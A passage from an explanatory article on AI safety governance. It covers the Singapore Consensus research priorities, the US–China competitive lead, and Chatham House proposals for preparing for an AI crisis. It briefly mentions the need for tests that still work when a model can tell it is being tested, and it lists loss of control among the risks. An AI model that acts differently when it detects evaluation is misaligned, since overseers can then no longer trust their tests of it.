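The *Singapore Consensus* sets out what researchers should work on next. Singapore's government held meetings in April 2025 and May 2026. Three lead writers and a steering committee turned the second meeting into a report, published in July (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, along with government institutes and advocacy groups.

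The contributors organize their priorities into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures. They added the fourth in 2026 because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. The most urgent problems include developing tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and protections that people can't easily remove from downloadable models.

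Bengio and colleagues call their paper "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document". They argue that sharing safety research serves every party "at little to no competitive cost", at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. For example, an American company's model does not get worse when a Chinese company learns a better way to test for bioweapons risk.

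A limit on development is different because a country that obeys it can lose ground to one that doesn't. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped for six months while Chinese companies continued at the same pace, the lead would shrink to about one month. Each government would therefore want to verify that the other had stopped. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. They also think the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home.

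A research agenda can also include everyone's priorities. The Singapore list covers loss of control, pandemics, child sexual abuse material and the effects of chatbots on mental health, so its contributors don't have to agree on which matters most, whereas people negotiating a limit would have to.

More research alone would not change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. So legislators still have to decide how strong those incentives should be.

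### Preparing for a crisis

Chatham House's researchers doubt that governments will agree on binding limits in normal conditions. They think a serious AI crisis could make agreement possible, as Chernobyl did for nuclear safety and the 2007–08 financial crisis did for banking. They do not want a crisis, but believe governments should prepare to use one well. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from case studies of the financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19 that governments respond better to crises when institutions, experts and monitoring systems are already in place.

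They published this in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face breach. The US–China channel resembles the diplomatic back-channels they recommended, and it came about without the kind of catastrophe they had in mind. It is only an agreement to talk, which is consistent with their view that binding limits are out of reach. The breach did not necessarily cause the policy changes that followed it. The Commission, for example, gained its enforcement powers on a date that the AI Act had fixed two years earlier.

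Three case studies also can't show how often a crisis leads to a bad agreement or to none at all. The researchers themselves call the global response to COVID-19 disjointed. A government that waits for a disaster to create political support would be taking a large risk.

The proposals from Wilkinson and colleagues vary in how much agreement they need. Officials can set up telephone contacts and run exercises without settling how dangerous AI is. Giving safety institutes formal crisis powers would take legislation in Britain, where UK AISI has no power to compel companies. They also want governments to draft treaties in advance, with "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that diplomats don't have to start from nothing in an emergency. Drafting is easier to begin because a treaty commits nobody until governments sign it. But the drafters would still have to define the red lines, a task that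 divided the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed.
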